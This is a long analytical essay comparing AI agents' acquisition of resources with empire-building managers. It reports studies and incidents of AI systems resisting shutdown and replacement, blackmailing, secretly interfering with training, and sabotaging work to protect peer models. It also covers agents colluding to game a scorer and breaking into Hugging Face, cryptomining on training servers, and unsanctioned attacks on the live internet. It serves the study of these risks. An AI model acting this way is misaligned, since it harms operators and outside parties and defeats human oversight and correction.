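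Titles had less effect when the models differed in ability. Barkett paired GPT-4.1-nano with an older, weaker model. When the stronger model had the senior title, the weaker one deferred in 78 per cent of trials and the stronger one in 37 per cent. When the weaker model had the senior title, both deferred in about 75 per cent. People often behave differently, since a title can outweigh evidence of competence in human groups.

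Barkett warns that AI systems might come to seek status, but his experiment did not test this. He assigned the models a rank and then had them decide whether to change a film rating. The experiment shows that a model can act out a place in a hierarchy, but not that a model called a team leader would ask for a larger team.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, address motive more directly. Earlier researchers had asked language models to choose between two outcomes at a time and found that the choices fit a consistent ranking. Zhou and Ackerman repeated this with seven models, using policies and the saving of human and animal lives across various countries, religions and species. A ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices with about 94 per cent accuracy.

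They then offered these outcomes as rewards. Each model wrote essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt offered an outcome the model ranked high, and the other offered one it ranked low. A panel of three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing the offers. Zhou and Ackerman ran similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt, to check that such changes could make the models write better or worse.

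| First prompt | Second prompt | Judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause as the prize | No cause named | 40.5% |

The first result was no better than chance across 8,400 pairs of prompts. A plea for effort and a more flattering job description each made a clear difference. Unlike Rauba and colleagues' gold miner, these models did not work harder for the outcomes they preferred.

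This is limited evidence about acquisitive behaviour, for two reasons. First, none of the prizes was power, rank or money for the model itself. Second, an agent can keep an idle machine by choosing to, without extra effort. The models chose very consistently, so an agent that preferred more resources might still take them when given the choice, even if offering it more resources would not improve its code.

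Direct tests of acquisition fit the idea that context matters. Azarm and colleagues found little power-seeking in their system-administration tasks, but when they told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, it readily did so. They gave this instruction to check that the test could detect power-seeking, so the result is weak evidence of the model's own inclinations. It does suggest that the low rate came from the models' defaults rather than an inability to seek power.

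Text about AI can also change how a model behaves. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, Berglund and others trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI called Pangolin answers in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Marks and colleagues also report that Tice and others (2026) made an assistant behave worse by adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to its pretraining text, and better by adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI.

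Jose and Stastny's invented documents did not stop misbehaviour from spreading, which is a reason for caution. However, Jose and Stastny tried to change the meaning of one practice in a model that had finished pretraining, while Tice and others changed pretraining itself, which may explain the different results. Stories about agents that hand back spare machines might therefore work better early in training than late, but neither experiment tested this.

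### How firmly an imitated motive holds

An imitated motive seems to depend more on context than an evolved one. A manager who enjoys being in charge brings that taste to every meeting, while a few words in a prompt can change how much a model defers or how well it writes. Operators therefore have some control that employers lack, but they can also bring out ambition by accident, for example by telling a coding agent that it is the hard-driving head of a growing infrastructure team.

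Some preferences do affect text outside the assistant's own turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it two tasks and tosses a coin to decide between them. The message stopped just before the user reported the result. In 88 per cent of cases the model continued with the side that led to the task it preferred, and in 1 per cent with the other side. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model it came from usually gave each side a probability of about half. Later training had evidently created a preference strong enough to affect what the model wrote as the user. The task it didn't prefer was planning to poison a city's water, so this preference was a good one, but training that rewarded acquisition might create a bad one in the same way.

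Drexler's view that learned patterns are easier to correct than built-in drives has some support, though he offers no measurements for it. Researchers studying GPT-4o found an internal pattern linked to morally dubious characters, and could increase or reduce the model's misbehaviour by adjusting it. Nobody can adjust a dog's wolfish traits or a manager's love of rank in this way.

Other evidence suggests imitated traits can persist without reward. Marks and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning got worse when it did. Training is unlikely to have rewarded the panic, so it probably came from human text. If a liking for spare resources sometimes helped with the task, training would reinforce it, making it harder to remove than panic.

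Penalties can also select the wrong character. Marks and colleagues expect that rewarding an assistant for claiming to have no instructions, when it has confidential ones, would make it more willing to lie in general. They would rather train it to say that it cannot discuss them. The same reasoning applies to a coding agent that sometimes asks for more machines than it needs. If its developers penalise every such request, the agent may stop seeking extra machines, or it may learn to take them without asking.

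## Lasting identity and who keeps the gains

A manager who enlarges her department can later draw a higher salary and take her reputation for running a big team to her next employer. Self-interest can explain her behaviour because the same person makes the effort and receives the gains. An AI agent may have learned ambition from human text, but it is much less clear who would gain if the agent acted on it.

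Suppose the firm's coding agent reserves ten hours of computing time for next week, then finishes its job today. The manager's counterpart could be the single run that made the reservation, an agent whose memory carries over from run to run, or the weights together with the family of models developers build from them.

### What survives the task

A single run keeps a record of its work, along with internal results that the model computed from earlier text and reuses for later text. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the run one lasting thing. Jonathan Birch thinks that little more than the transcript connects one step to the next, and he calls the lasting conversation partner an illusion. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue in reply that the internal results connect the steps much more richly. In Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, the prediction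 that follows 100 fragments of text draws on 64,000 links to them, each carrying 128 numbers.

Even so, these links end when the run does. The run has the password, so it can hold the ten hours today, but it won't exist next week to use them. It resembles a manager who wins four new posts on the afternoon she retires, except that she would keep her reputation. The run could gain only by continuing past the end of its task.

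An agent with memory has a better chance of keeping its gains. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people are talking to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory, not to a model or a piece of hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* illustrates this with an Amazon shopping cart, which may run on servers around the world even though the shopper deals with a single cart. On Chalmers's view, the same entity can continue even when a different model takes over the conversation. The idea extends fairly naturally to an agent that reads its own saved notes at the start of each job. Next week's run would find the reservation in the notes, log in with the saved password and finish its work sooner.

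This is close to the manager's position, but finishing sooner benefits the agent only if it helps with something the agent wants. Beckmann and Butlin, citing Register, say that an entity without reasonably coherent desires has no coherent interests, so it seems that nothing can benefit or harm it. An agent that takes up whatever goal the next user types might lack such desires, however good its memory.

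The weights last longest but seem least able to gain, since they are normally the same whether the firm holds ten spare hours or none. Chalmers also objects that one model behaves too differently across conversations to have a single character. A model family can prosper in a sense, because developers keep improving models that customers pay for. This is a little like a manager benefiting from a good reputation, but ten idle hours would not improve the family's reputation, and the bill for them might harm it.

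| Candidate | What persists after the task | Can it hold the ten hours? | Can it benefit from them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single run | Nothing, unless someone saves its record | Until it ends | Only by continuing to run |
| An agent with memory | Notes, accounts and passwords | Yes, while the accounts stay open | Yes, if it has lasting aims and a later job needs the hours |
| The weights or model family | The weights and any successors | Only through runs that have access | Only if the hours affect which models developers keep or train |

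### Acquiring for someone else, or for no one

Suppose that making the reservation costs the agent the equivalent of 1 hour of work, and that the ten hours are worth 10 if somebody it cares about uses them. If the chance of that is $q$, the agent's expected gain is

$$10q - 1,$$

which is positive when $q$ is above 0.1. A run that cares only about itself and ends today has a $q$ of 0, so the reservation is a loss of 1. An agent with memory that has an even chance of needing the hours next week can expect to gain 4.

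Now suppose the run ends today but has the goal of making the firm's program as fast as possible, well past the point where the firm cares. If next week's run has the same goal, that goal is served equally well whichever run uses the hours. Again, $q$ is 0.5 and the expected gain is 4, although nothing that could be called a self has survived. Similarly, the founder of a charity may spend her last year building up an endowment that she will never see spent.

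An agent that reserves machines out of habit, like the one in the worked example of training by reward, makes no such calculation, so it would behave the same way without a beneficiary. The lack of a beneficiary is therefore evidence against only one explanation, that the agent acquires things for itself. This matters a good deal to the analogy, since Jensen relied largely on managers' self-interest, but the firm's machines may still stand idle.

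The line between self-interest and a shared goal may not be sharp. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that personal identity is not what makes it rational to care specially about one's own future. Moore and Gottlieb's *Never forget where you came from* summarizes one of his cases, in which a person's future copy is not her, but she has just as much reason for special concern for that copy. A run that reasoned this way could save machines for next week's run much as a worker saves for her own retirement.

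### Knowledge without a self

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler accepts that AI systems will need lasting knowledge and skills for complex work, but denies that they need a lasting self. If he is right, they could do this work without a lasting self to keep the gains. His example is fleet learning, in which many running copies of a system pool their experience and all receive the same update. If one delivery robot slips on a wet ramp, every robot can learn to slow down there, and none of them has to survive for the lesson to last. He adds that developers increasingly build applications from dozens of models that start up for a short task and then stop. He also thinks that a self with a drive to preserve itself is of no use for performing tasks.

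Some kinds of memory fit this description well. A note that the tests run faster on the second group of machines is useful to any later run without giving it a reason to hold those machines. The strongest objection is that whatever carries knowledge forward can also carry goals and possessions. A good handover note for a long project lists unfinished plans, open accounts and how to access them. A later run that reads "keep the reservation open" can do so even if it has no wish to survive.

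An AI agent may not need a lasting identity to act on a past objection; a written record of one may be enough. In a simulation described in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that it had worked for two months on a project at a fictional AI laboratory and had become its technical lead in all but name. Gemini started with almost no memory of its own. It read saved messages, written by the researchers but presented as its own, that objected to a planned change to a model. It took up the objection, and in 11 of 20 runs it secretly interfered with the training. However, the researchers were searching for failures and did not report a version without the history, so the history may not have caused the interference. Ten of the other models they tested never interfered secretly.

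Drexler could answer that operators choose what goes into an agent's memory. His argument shows that a firm can keep lasting knowledge without an agent that has a lasting self, but not that firms will keep the two separate. The most convenient kinds of memory tend to mix them.

### What a model counts as itself

A model's view of what "I" refers to is much easier to change than a person's sense of which body is hers. Hao and Ho (2026) changed it in five openly available models in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They trained copies of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that identified it with one of five things, such as its weights or its current run. The dialogues defined what the model was and what would end it, and Hao and Ho removed anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value.

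They then described a maintainer's proposal to permanently end one of these things without affecting the quality of the work. In a separate test, the maintainer proposed to shut the model down and give its work to either an identical copy or an unrelated model.

| Trained to identify with | Rise in refusals to end that thing | Accepted an identical copy | Accepted an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
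| Its weights | 45 points | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 27 points | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 8 points | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 24 points | 84% | 13% |
| Its current run | 52 points | 11% | 5% |
| No such training | – | 47% | 58% |

The models mostly protected what they had been trained to identify with, and many became more willing to give up the rest. Those that identified with their weights resisted deletion of all copies of those weights, but usually accepted their own shutdown if the same weights survived elsewhere. Those that identified with the current run accepted almost no substitute for it.

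None of these questions involved spare resources, but the results suggest how each model might treat the ten hours. A model that identifies with its goal could treat next week's run as itself, so saving the hours would be self-interested after all. One that identifies with its current run would have no use for them unless it could prolong that run. Both conclusions go beyond the evidence, which consists of choices between labelled options in imagined situations. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, so they could not tell how much the figures would vary if they repeated the training.

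### Protecting the task or protecting the run

Palisade, a research group, tested in 2025 whether models would prevent their own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the models were instructed to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3, zero for GPT-5 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of runs when Palisade told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

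A model that resists in this set-up may be protecting itself or the maths task, which it can't finish once it has stopped. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tried to separate these explanations with a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version.

| What the researchers told the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
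| It must allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, with shutdown only after the task | 100% |

Their measure was stricter than Palisade's because it counted a brief look around the file system as a failure, so the 7 per cent does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in all the other runs. The last version is the most informative about identity, because once the model has submitted its answers, shutdown threatens only the run itself and not the task. Gemini never resisted in this version. Neither did o3 or another OpenAI model, o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

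One reader of the Google DeepMind study argued that the models had still worked out that staying on would help them reach their goal, and had merely given more weight to a clear instruction. That reasoning would remain a danger, the reader said, because developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut. One of the investigators replied that a narrow version of the reasoning, in which shutdown would stop this particular task, was enough to explain the results, and that there was no sign of a general tendency to stay running.

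The investigator's reading, which better fits the last version of the test, implies that a coding agent might resist losing its machines during a job but give them up readily when the job ends. But the models may not have treated the threat as real. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply without a warning, its written reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Thorstad adds that Palisade studied only one task, and that the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came mostly from Grok 4.

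### Threats of replacement

Anthropic's 2025 experiments, reported in *Agentic Misalignment*, put more pressure on the models. Researchers gave models harmless business goals and control of an email account at a fictional company. The company then planned to replace the model with a newer version, or changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal. Models from every developer tested sometimes harmed the company, for instance through blackmail, when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

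The Decoder reports that many of them still resorted to blackmail when their goals matched the company's and it planned to replace them only for better performance. This looks more like self-protection than anything in the maths test. But the models' explanations often cited distrust of the replacement, so some may have been protecting the work as they saw it. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2025), that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, while real work usually offers other options.

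According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely on the same test, whereas Claude Opus 4 resorted to it up to 96 per cent of the time. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company's belief that the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. If so, the models imitated a motive from human text, and later training suppressed it, at least in a scenario Anthropic knew about. Lynch and colleagues looked for new kinds of failure in 2026 models from six developers instead of repeating the blackmail test.

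Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, designed a test in which a model concerned only with the task would have reason to accept replacement. They gave 23 models 1,000 pairs of benchmark results in which a candidate system scored better on average than the one in use. Each model judged every pair twice, once as the system in use and once as the candidate. A model showed self-preservation bias if it rejected the upgrade in the first role and recommended it in the second. Switching costs could justify keeping the old system, but not this reversal, because they would be the same in both roles.

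Thirteen of the models did this in more than 40 per cent of cases. The rate was 61 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the bias may have come from arguing for an assigned side, so Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge the systems as outsiders. In the role of the candidate, models mostly gave the same verdicts as they did as outsiders. The most biased models departed from their outsider verdicts when they played the system in use, so resistance to replacement explains the pattern better than general advocacy.

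The models' resistance to being replaced also depended on which system would replace them. When Migliarini and colleagues described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system, one model's bias fell from 33 to 17 per cent. In a version with real products, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89 per cent of trials and by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 27 per cent, although Claude had the stronger results. This could reflect an attachment to the model family, or something the model had learned about which products work well together. A low rate of bias is not always a sign of good judgement, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually agreed to be replaced even by models with worse scores.

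### Giving an agent a future

A coding agent that starts each job with no notes and no open accounts has little of a manager's stake in the future. Operators can unintentionally give it that stake by adding features that make it more convenient to use over months. Saved notes let a later run use resources that an earlier run set aside. A fixed name and a public account let the agent build a reputation, which later runs can use and an angry user can damage.

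Lynch and colleagues mention a real case of an agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives a model broad permissions to act on a person's behalf. After a volunteer maintainer of the programming library matplotlib rejected the agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind. It may have been defending its standing as a contributor, or only trying to get the code accepted.

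Influence over new models could benefit even the weights or the model family. In another of Hao and Ho's scenarios, a model has built a more capable successor under an operator's instructions and must decide how to set it up. Models without the identity training had the successor follow the operator in 96 per cent of answers. Those trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences did so in only 41 to 46 per cent, and trained the successor as their own continuation about as often. Those that identified with their weights or current run, which the successor would not share, still had it follow the operator about 85 per cent of the time.

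If the agent with ten spare hours also helps to train its developer's next model, it could use those hours to produce examples that pass on its own goal. The firm with the coding agent has a simpler problem. It can attach each reservation to a job instead of to the agent, cancel the reservation when the job closes, and delete the password from the notes. In next week's run, the agent would still know that the second group of machines is faster, but it would have to ask before using that group.

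## Many copies of one agent

The firm has so far run its coding agent one job at a time. If the agent is useful, the firm may run a thousand instances at once, all with the same weights. A company's thousand managers are different people who compete for the same budget and won't conspire unless somebody persuades them. Copies of one model may differ much less, so a tendency that a company could tolerate in its managers may cause more trouble in its agents.

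### Rare lapses

Suppose a manager makes 1,000 important decisions in her career, and each time there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that she takes something her job doesn't need. The chance that she ever does so is

$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095,$$

or about 10 per cent. Most managers like her retire with a clean record. A model with the same chance of a lapse in each run, used for 100,000 runs a day, lapses ten times a day on average.

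The model is no more acquisitive than the manager. A hundred careers like hers would also contain ten lapses, but they would be spread over decades and probably many employers. The harm from ten lapses a day depends on whether their effects accumulate. If each lapse leaves one machine idle until the firm releases it at the end of the run, the firm pays for ten idle machines. But if an instance leaves a password where other instances can find it, that single lapse can give thousands of them access.

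### One trait in every copy

If each of 1,000 managers has an independent 5 per cent chance of being an empire-builder, about 50 of them will be, and the number will rarely fall outside 36 to 64. If there is instead a 5 per cent chance that training gave one model the same trait, either nearly all of its 1,000 instances have it or nearly none do. The average is still about 50, but there is now a 5 per cent chance of nearly 1,000 empire-builders.

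| | 1,000 independent managers | 1,000 instances of one model | 100 instances each of ten independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number with the trait | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that none has it | Almost zero | 95% | 60% |
| Chance that more than half have it | Almost zero | 5% | About 3 in a million |

If 50 of a company's 1,000 managers are empire-builders, some of the other 950 will object when a colleague tries to take their budget. If every instance of an AI agent is an empire-builder, there may be nobody left to object. Using several models makes this much less likely if the models are independent, but models trained on similar text by similar methods may not be.

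Copies don't always act alike, because behaviour also depends on the prompt and on the work so far. When Barkett gave two copies of one model different titles, they deferred at very different rates. A shared trait may therefore stay hidden until many copies face the same situation.

### Why copies might cooperate

Suppose one of 100 instances can spend an hour writing a tool that saves each of them six minutes. The tool saves ten hours in total, but an instance that cares only about its own task spends an hour to save six minutes. In general, if helping costs $c$ and brings a benefit $b$ to each of $n$ instances, the helper gains

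$$b - c$$

if its goal covers only its own task, and

$$nb - c$$

if its goal covers everyone's. Dunleavy's official, who shares the benefit of a larger budget with hundreds of colleagues, is in much the same position as the selfish instance. Managers get round this problem with pay, favours and trust.

Copies might not need any of these. If their goal is an outcome that any of them could bring about, such as a faster program, helping another instance serves the helper's own goal. Training may also have taught them to work in teams. Even a selfish instance might expect its copies to choose as it does, and so treat its decision as a choice between all of them helping and none of them helping. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one instance's choice does not cause another's.

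Developers can make cooperation between copies harder by giving them separate tasks and no shared memory, and by training each one to care only about its own run. Rauba and colleagues point out that each copy has information the others lack, because an agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents cooperated even though they had separate tasks and scores, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated their behaviour with help from Redwood Research, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account.

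On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way, which they had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them found that it could leave messages for the others in a software store they all used, and it asked for help. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used the store to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

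Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They had also read the paper describing the test, which led them to believe that the scorer would check how they got those answers. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI was not running. Some hoped to learn more about the scorer from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 11 July, hundreds of agents broke into its systems. METR estimates that about 700 took part in total.

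Early on 12 July, most of the agents on the board suddenly stopped, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes one agent that judged the attack malicious and stayed out. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human or reporting the behaviour outside the board, but none did. Among a thousand different people, at least a few would probably have told somebody.

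The agents also shared some restraint. One wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent, which had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

About 95 per cent of the attackers were instances of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5 per cent were instances of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models worked together, so cooperation did not require identical weights, although having the same developer may have helped.

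METR noticed no free-riding and found few explicit trades. Some agents risked or ended their own runs to get information for the others. Many of these agents had already seen an answer and thought the scorer would fail them for it, so although their behavior looks like concern for everyone's tasks, their $c$ in the formula was close to zero. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, so $n$ was large.

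The agents still needed some persuading. Coordinating agents sent recruiters to find others with little computing budget left. One agent promised to make a sacrifice and then tried to put it off for two hours, until another urged it to keep its word. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment abandoned its own attempt because it risked failing its task. The agents also couldn't take trust for granted, and some began to sign their messages cryptographically after one accidentally posted under another's name.

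### Accumulation or a shared task

METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Each could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
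| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

About 60 of them acted mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or records. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The figures are rough because METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

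On this evidence, the attack was mostly a shared effort to complete a task. The agents gained access they did not need, since they could have passed by submitting the answers they had on the first day. But most thought they needed it, much as a department head might hire four extra people because she misread her instructions. There are also some signs of accumulation for its own sake. Two thirds of the agents had a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials, and agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

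One agent came closer to building an empire. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR chose at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. OpenAI had not authorized it to do this. It had taken over much of this work from the agent that started the board. That agent handed over its notes because the new agent had the same task and a larger budget, whereas an empire-building manager would be unlikely to give work away so readily.

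A better test would be whether the agents gave up their access once they no longer needed it, but most of the coordinators stopped before finishing. OpenAI also limited the investigation to events up to 13 July. That day, agents obtained administrator credentials for the software store, and METR does not know whether they used them. OpenAI has said its agents compromised more of its systems over the following days.

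Commenters on a forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised these limits and OpenAI's power to redact the findings. METR stands by its conclusions and says that any redaction important to those conclusions is noted in the text. But METR could not rerun the main model, so it could not check whether the agents would have behaved differently with solvable tasks.

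### Protecting other models

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could expect some help with their own tasks. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested whether models would protect another model when their task gave them no reason to. It covered eight models from six developers, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

A follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the set-up. In one scenario, a model works for a fictional company and writes a financial report on another AI agent, its peer. Under company rules, a C grade leads to shutdown, and the peer's figures merit a C. In another, the model moves recent files off a server before the company wipes it, and the rules require the model to leave the peer's weights behind. The model also reads saved memories of past games with the peer, which give the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out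 of 10.

Dawn Song, who led the research, explained in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the instructions never mentioned protecting the peer. All eight models protected it at least some of the time, by introducing errors into their work, disabling shutdown settings or copying the peer's weights to another server. They did this up to 99 per cent of the time in some cases, and more often for more cooperative peers, but they protected uncooperative ones too. They also resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present. The follow-up reproduced the protection of peers in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two real programming tools.

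These tests may overstate how often models would behave this way in ordinary work. The standard prompt told them to plan carefully and that they needed no permission to complete the task, which may have encouraged them to act on their own. Fortune also describes research by Google DeepMind suggesting that models' efforts to save themselves in earlier tests came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of their goal. Whether models protect their peers might also depend on the prompt's wording.

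*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, tested five sizes of Qwen 3.5. The smaller models protected their peers more often, and a friendlier peer only sometimes made a difference. If smaller models are worse at following company rules, some apparent loyalty may be confusion.

None of these models gained machines or money for itself. But a model that keeps a failing peer running leaves the company with an agent it does not want, much as the protected managers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study kept old plants open. All eight models kept a failing peer running, so using models from several developers may provide less protection than the table of independent models suggests.

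The results also matter to firms that use one copy of a model to check another. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand very long records, although instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them.

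### Testing and correcting every copy

Shared dispositions also help overseers, because a test of one instance is evidence about all the others. Suppose again that there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has the trait. An instance with the trait hoards machines in 20 per cent of tests, and one without it does so in 0.1 per cent. If the first test shows hoarding, the chance that the model has the trait rises to

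$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.2}{0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.001} \approx 0.91.$$

If 20 tests show none, the chance falls to about 0.06 per cent. To learn as much about 1,000 independent managers, an employer would have to test each of them 20 times.

Rare lapses take more testing. If a model lapses at random once in 10,000 runs, a developer needs about 30,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one lapse. That is far more than anyone could do with a manager, but researchers already test models on this scale. Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials in the shutdown experiments reported in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. It found that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where a developer sets a model's standing instructions.

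Such tests are informative only if they resemble the work the model will later do. A developer that tested one agent at a time would have missed most of what happened in July, because the agents did things together that none could have done alone. But testing many agents together is also risky, since the attack on Hugging Face began during a test.

When developers find a bad trait, they can retrain the model once and replace every copy. No employer can correct a thousand managers this way. A mistake in the retraining would also reach every copy, so developers would have to test the new version in bulk as well.

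A developer can also withdraw a model. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. This removed every copy from use but also prevented METR from questioning the model. Withdrawal is harder when customers depend on a model. An employer can dismiss one manager and keep the rest, but withdrawing a model stops all its instances, including those that did nothing wrong.

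## What AI agents have been seen to acquire

By the autumn of 2026, developers and evaluators had published enough incidents and experiments to compare the analogy with what AI agents do. Many of these agents broke rules, which is different from building an empire. The head of the records department, for example, broke no rule when she asked for four extra staff, got them and kept them.

### Overreach, surplus-taking and retention

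Agents can take too much in three ways, which differ in how closely they resemble empire-building. Overreach is when an agent, to finish its task, takes more than it is permitted to. Surplus-taking is when it takes more than the task needs, with or without permission. Retention is when it keeps or adds to its holdings after the task is done.

Suppose the firm allows its coding agent ten machines. Taking twelve is overreach, even if the job needs twelve. Taking ten when the job needs eight is surplus-taking, even though ten is within the allowance. Still holding any of them a week after the firm closed the job is retention.

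An agent resembles an empire-building manager only when it takes more than its task requires or keeps resources after the task is done. An agent that overreaches to finish a task is more like a manager who overspends to deliver a project on time. She may do serious harm, but she has no reason to keep spending once the project is finished.

*Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of language-model agents, makes a similar distinction. It classifies an attack on another agent as self-preservation if the attacker needs the resources to survive, and as power-seeking if the attacker is already secure. An observer has to know what the attacker needed to classify the attack, and incident reports often leave that unclear.

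### Mining on the training servers

The best-known case of surplus-taking involves ROME, a programming agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team trained by reward and described in *Let It Flow* (2025). A firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs and coincided with times when the agent was running code. From the logs, the developers found that the agent had started these actions itself. It had diverted processors from training to mining and, in one case, opened a remote-access channel to an outside computer. The agent had not been prompted to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

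On this account, the mining was surplus-taking. The developers call such behaviour an instrumental side effect of training by reward, but coins would not normally help an agent pass a programming test, so it is unclear what further goal the mining served. The agent may have been imitating people in its pretraining text who mine on other people's machines, or trying actions more or less at random. The developers do not report how often the behaviour occurred or who would have received the coins. The case is therefore good evidence that surplus-taking can happen in training, but weak evidence about how often or why. The developers responded by training the agent on examples of risky tasks done safely.

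### AISI's 122 runs

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a July test in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

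Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so they were not all independent lapses.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The technical report (excerpted in Willison, 2026) suggests that the agent mistook the project for part of the challenge. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

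AISI concludes that the agents acted to complete their task, which makes this overreach. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had specifically told them to leave outsiders alone. Willison, a software developer, found the attacks unsurprising under these conditions. The overall rate of 8 per cent applies to agents that AISI had set to work as attackers with few restrictions, so it may be a poor guide to how often a coding agent would overreach in an office.

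One part of the case comes closer to retention. An agent left public messages telling others working on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used those accounts. The accounts outlasted the run that created them, as an empire-builder's extra positions outlast a project, but the later agents were still working on the challenge the accounts were created to solve.

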